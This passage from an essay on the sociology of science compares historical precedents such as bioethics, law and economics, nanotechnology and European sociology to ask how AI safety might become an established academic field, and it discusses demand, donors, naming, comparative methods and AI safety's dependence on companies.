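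Outside funding can also help researchers keep working on those questions. Conservation biologists borrowed population genetics without giving up their mission, partly because charities and wildlife agencies paid for work that geneticists would have found dull. FAccT plays some of this role for AI ethics, though its sponsors include companies that its papers study.

### Demand for graduates and experts

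Outside demand matches the outcomes better than any other column. Computer science, computer security and conservation biology had plenty of it and gained secure places in universities. AI ethics has had some demand and partial success, while the marginal fields had almost no demand.

It is less clear that demand comes first. Voříšek's earlier comparison of European sociology suggested that the discipline grew slowly in some small democracies because there were few jobs for sociologists. Duller finds this unconvincing because he would expect a job market to develop only after there are sociologists to hire. Strategic management is evidence against Duller's view, since American business schools had to teach the subject when there was still little research on it.

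Bioethics gives him more support. Baker reports that in a 1983 survey of more than 400 of the larger American hospitals, only 4.3 percent had an ethics committee. A presidential commission published a model law for setting up committees, and by 1985 the share was 60 percent. The two percentages may not cover the same kinds of hospital, but the increase is too large for that to explain it. In 1988 the body that accredits hospitals began requiring a committee or an equivalent. By then theologians and philosophers had been working on medical ethics full-time for well over a decade, so they were prepared for the sudden demand and benefited from it. When medical schools began to require courses, teachers used a textbook by two bioethicists because doctors had not written one.

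Donors can create some of the demand. Muehlhauser, drawing on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles, describes how law and economics, the economic analysis of legal rules, spread through American law schools without an accreditation rule requiring it. Henry Manne, who did most of the early organizing, ran economics courses for law professors and judges, and by 1990 about 40 percent of federal judges had attended one. Conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989 to build the field. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programs, other schools felt they had to keep up, and eight more opened programs between 1986 and 1989.

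This is less encouraging for the donors who support AI safety than it looks, because economists already had great prestige and lawyers had left them easy problems. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, joked that he got tenure for noticing that in bankruptcy a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Researchers who must show that a powerful system will never do something dangerous probably face harder problems.

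### Adopting, changing and losing a name

A new name can bring together people who didn't know they had colleagues, but it doesn't commit them to the same questions. *Computing complex systems* (Li Vigni, 2025) credits the Santa Fe Institute's "complexity" label with uniting researchers who had been studying complex systems in isolation, and Langton's workshop did the same for artificial life. But physicists who study the properties of matter had used the word "complexity" since the 1970s without adopting it as a label. In his earlier study of complexity institutes, Li Vigni found some whose members took the word from that tradition, often ignored the Santa Fe Institute and sometimes despised it.

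Changing a name has worked best when the research changed too. Renaming NASA's radio search in the early 1990s did not save it. The name "technosignatures" did better, partly because it came with cheaper kinds of search. The professors who changed "business policy" to "strategic management" were also replacing case discussions with statistical research.

Drexler lost the word "nanotechnology" to chemists and materials scientists, who had laboratories and government grants. Duller describes two comparable losses in sociology. In Ireland, Catholic priests built a sociology based on church teaching, borrowing some of the international discipline's methods but dismissing most of its ideas as "secular sociology". In Portugal, the dictator António Salazar considered sociology a disguised form of socialism, and scholars could hardly use the word until his regime fell in 1974. A few continued sociological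 research without the name, which would have made their work hard for a student or donor to find. New institutions appeared quickly once the ban ended.

AI safety has gone through all three experiences in about ten years. Its early members adopted the name, some changed to "alignment", and the community lost control of the original term as other researchers used it more broadly. It kept its people and most of its money, so it has lost much less than Drexler did. But the broader use makes the community's progress harder to measure, since many of the safety papers in Silva's count may come from people who don't share the founders' worries.

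### What ten precedents cannot settle

If each of the seven columns between a field's name and its outcome had only two possible entries, there would be 2^7 = 128 combinations, and ten precedents can fill at most ten. The columns also tend to vary together. The next table sorts the precedents by only two columns.

| | Publicity before results | Little or no publicity before results |
|---|---|---|
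| **Some or strong outside demand** | Astrobiology | Computer science, computer security, conservation biology, AI ethics |
| **Weak or no outside demand** | Complexity science, artificial life, SETI, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology | No case |

All the fields that lacked customers had early publicity, and astrobiology was the only field with customers that also had it. We therefore can't tell whether the five fields in the bottom row suffered from too little demand or too much publicity. Low demand may also lead to publicity, because a group that nobody needs has more reason to appeal to the public. AI safety has had both early publicity and growing demand. Only astrobiology is in a similar position, and it had NASA's support from the start.

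The choice of cases is also a problem, because people remember these fields as successes or as warnings, and a field that died within five years leaves few records. Suppose that 40 new communities had a government customer and 4 of them became established fields, while 60 had no customer and 6 became established. The success rate would be 10 percent either way, so having a customer would have made no difference. But a historian who compared the four successes that had customers with a few well-known failures that did not would conclude that having a customer determined the outcome. Frickel and Gross illustrated their theory with both successful and unsuccessful movements, which is better than using successes alone, but examples chosen to illustrate a theory are a weak test of it.

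Many of the histories also come from people with a stake in them. Rice and Rosen had taught in the department they described, and Darwin was settling scores. German, writing for the Santa Fe Institute, repeats George Cowan's account that the idea for the institute came from a gathering of intellectuals in Aspen, Colorado, in the summer of 1956, 28 years before it opened. Cowan may well have remembered correctly, but other people must have left such gatherings with similar hopes and founded nothing.

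Finally, the quality of the research might explain most of the outcomes without appeal to social factors. It may be impossible to revive frozen people or build assemblers, whereas computers plainly worked. Sponsors also prefer research that works, so a field with good results is likely to attract demand too, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

The best evidence that acceptance depends on more than the quality of a field's ideas comes from cases where similar ideas had different outcomes. Bioethicists in America and Europe were discussing the same medical advances, but only the Americans took over from doctors. Baker reports that in the Netherlands the medical association negotiated euthanasia rules with the legal authorities and involved no bioethicists in any major decision. The quality of its ideas can't explain strategic management's early posts either.

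### A better comparative test

In his interview with Muehlhauser, Frickel called for comparative studies that would show whether some kinds of university are better at producing new movements, and whether some areas of science never produce any. His model was research on political protest. Sociologists have gone through decades of newspaper reports and recorded the size, length and tactics of each protest, and how the authorities responded. Frickel hoped to do something similar for intellectual movements, perhaps with data on journal articles and software that sorts texts by topic. In 2014 he had not yet worked out how to identify the movements systematically.

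The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced a method for comparing a moderate number of cases in his 1987 book *The Comparative Method*. *The origins, development, and application of Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Marx, Rihoux and Ragin, 2013) explains that the method relies on set theory and Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false statements. It is meant to combine some strengths of statistics and detailed case studies.

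A researcher lists the conditions that might matter and records whether each condition and the outcome are present in each case. Cases with the same combination of conditions go into the same row of a table. A condition is necessary if it is present whenever the outcome occurs. A combination is sufficient if the outcome occurs whenever that combination is present. When two rows have the same outcome and differ in only one condition, the researcher can drop that condition. For example, if fields with strong demand gained posts whether or not their founders were famous, fame would not be part of the explanation for those fields.

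Duller used this method to compare sociology in 25 European countries after the Second World War. He counted the discipline as established if sociologists had a national association, a specialist journal and their own degree by the mid-1960s. Eight democracies and three socialist countries passed. He tested five conditions:

- Sociologists from before the war could continue their work.
- The country was a liberal democracy.
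- A socialist government relaxed its control after Stalin's death.
- A larger neighbour had the same language and an established sociology.
- The Catholic Church had a strong influence on politics and universities.

Every successful country was either a democracy or a socialist state that had relaxed its control, so some political freedom appears to have been necessary, but it was not sufficient. The democracies that succeeded also had neither a large neighbour of the kind Duller describes nor a politically powerful Catholic Church. Students and governments could use such a neighbour's universities instead of building their own. This comparison has an advantage over the table of eleven fields because all 25 countries had access to much the same discipline. The quality of its ideas is therefore unlikely to explain why the discipline did well in Czechoslovakia and badly in Austria.

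Duller's study also shows that a few conditions can produce more combinations than the available cases cover. His five conditions allow 32 combinations, of which only 11 occurred. Eight were impossible because no country could be both a liberal democracy and a socialist state. In 21 of the countries, a large neighbour and a powerful Catholic Church were either both present or both absent, so he could not tell which had mattered. He recommends returning to case studies to find out. In the table of precedents, it is likewise hard to separate the effects of demand and publicity.

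A good test of which conditions help new research fields win acceptance would start with a list of communities chosen without regard to their outcomes, such as every scientific society or workshop series founded in one decade. Researchers would code each community's conditions from documents written in its first few years, without knowing what became of it. They would also ask outside specialists to rate the early research, to check whether quality alone predicts the outcome. The sample should include several countries, and researchers should look especially hard for cases missing from the table, such as fields with neither customers nor publicity. The study would have to follow each community for about thirty years, so historians could do this for fields that began in the 1980s but not for recent ones.

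### How AI safety differs from every precedent

AI safety depends on companies for both jobs and access to what it studies, more heavily than any of the earlier fields did. Hackers could buy a copy of Microsoft's software and attack it at home, and journalists could check COMPAS scores against public records. AI safety's dependence on companies pushes it away from universities and towards being absorbed into the companies' own engineering. It also makes the field harder to trust, because outside scientists often can't repeat experiments that require access to a model's internals. Laws that gave independent researchers access would push the field towards universities, because professors could then do work that now requires a job at a company.

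**The subject changes within months.** Computer science teachers had to replace their material every few years, but the models that AI safety researchers study may be out of date before a journal has reviewed their paper. If companies replace their leading models every six months, a student who takes five years to finish a doctorate will see ten generations. This pace favours online forums and short training programs over journals and degrees, which makes it harder to establish a separate academic field. Computer scientists eventually dealt with the problem by finding results about algorithms that hold on any machine. AI safety researchers whose methods work on one model after another would have a similar claim to permanent posts.

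**Machines may do parts of the research.** Language models already sort papers for studies like Silva's, and some referees let them write reviews. If they take over more of the work, a small group could attempt projects that once needed too many people, such as software proofs, which specialists in the 1970s and 1980s wrote at a rate of a few lines a day. In other ways, automation mostly makes it harder for a field to establish itself in universities. Employers who need fewer junior researchers have less reason to hire its graduates, and the companies with the most computing power could produce most of the results.

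Automation would also create a problem of trust that other fields have not had, because a model that helps to test other models is itself one of the systems whose behaviour is in doubt. Governments and other scientists might therefore want people who can check the results independently. Universities would be an obvious place to employ them, since they don't sell the models.
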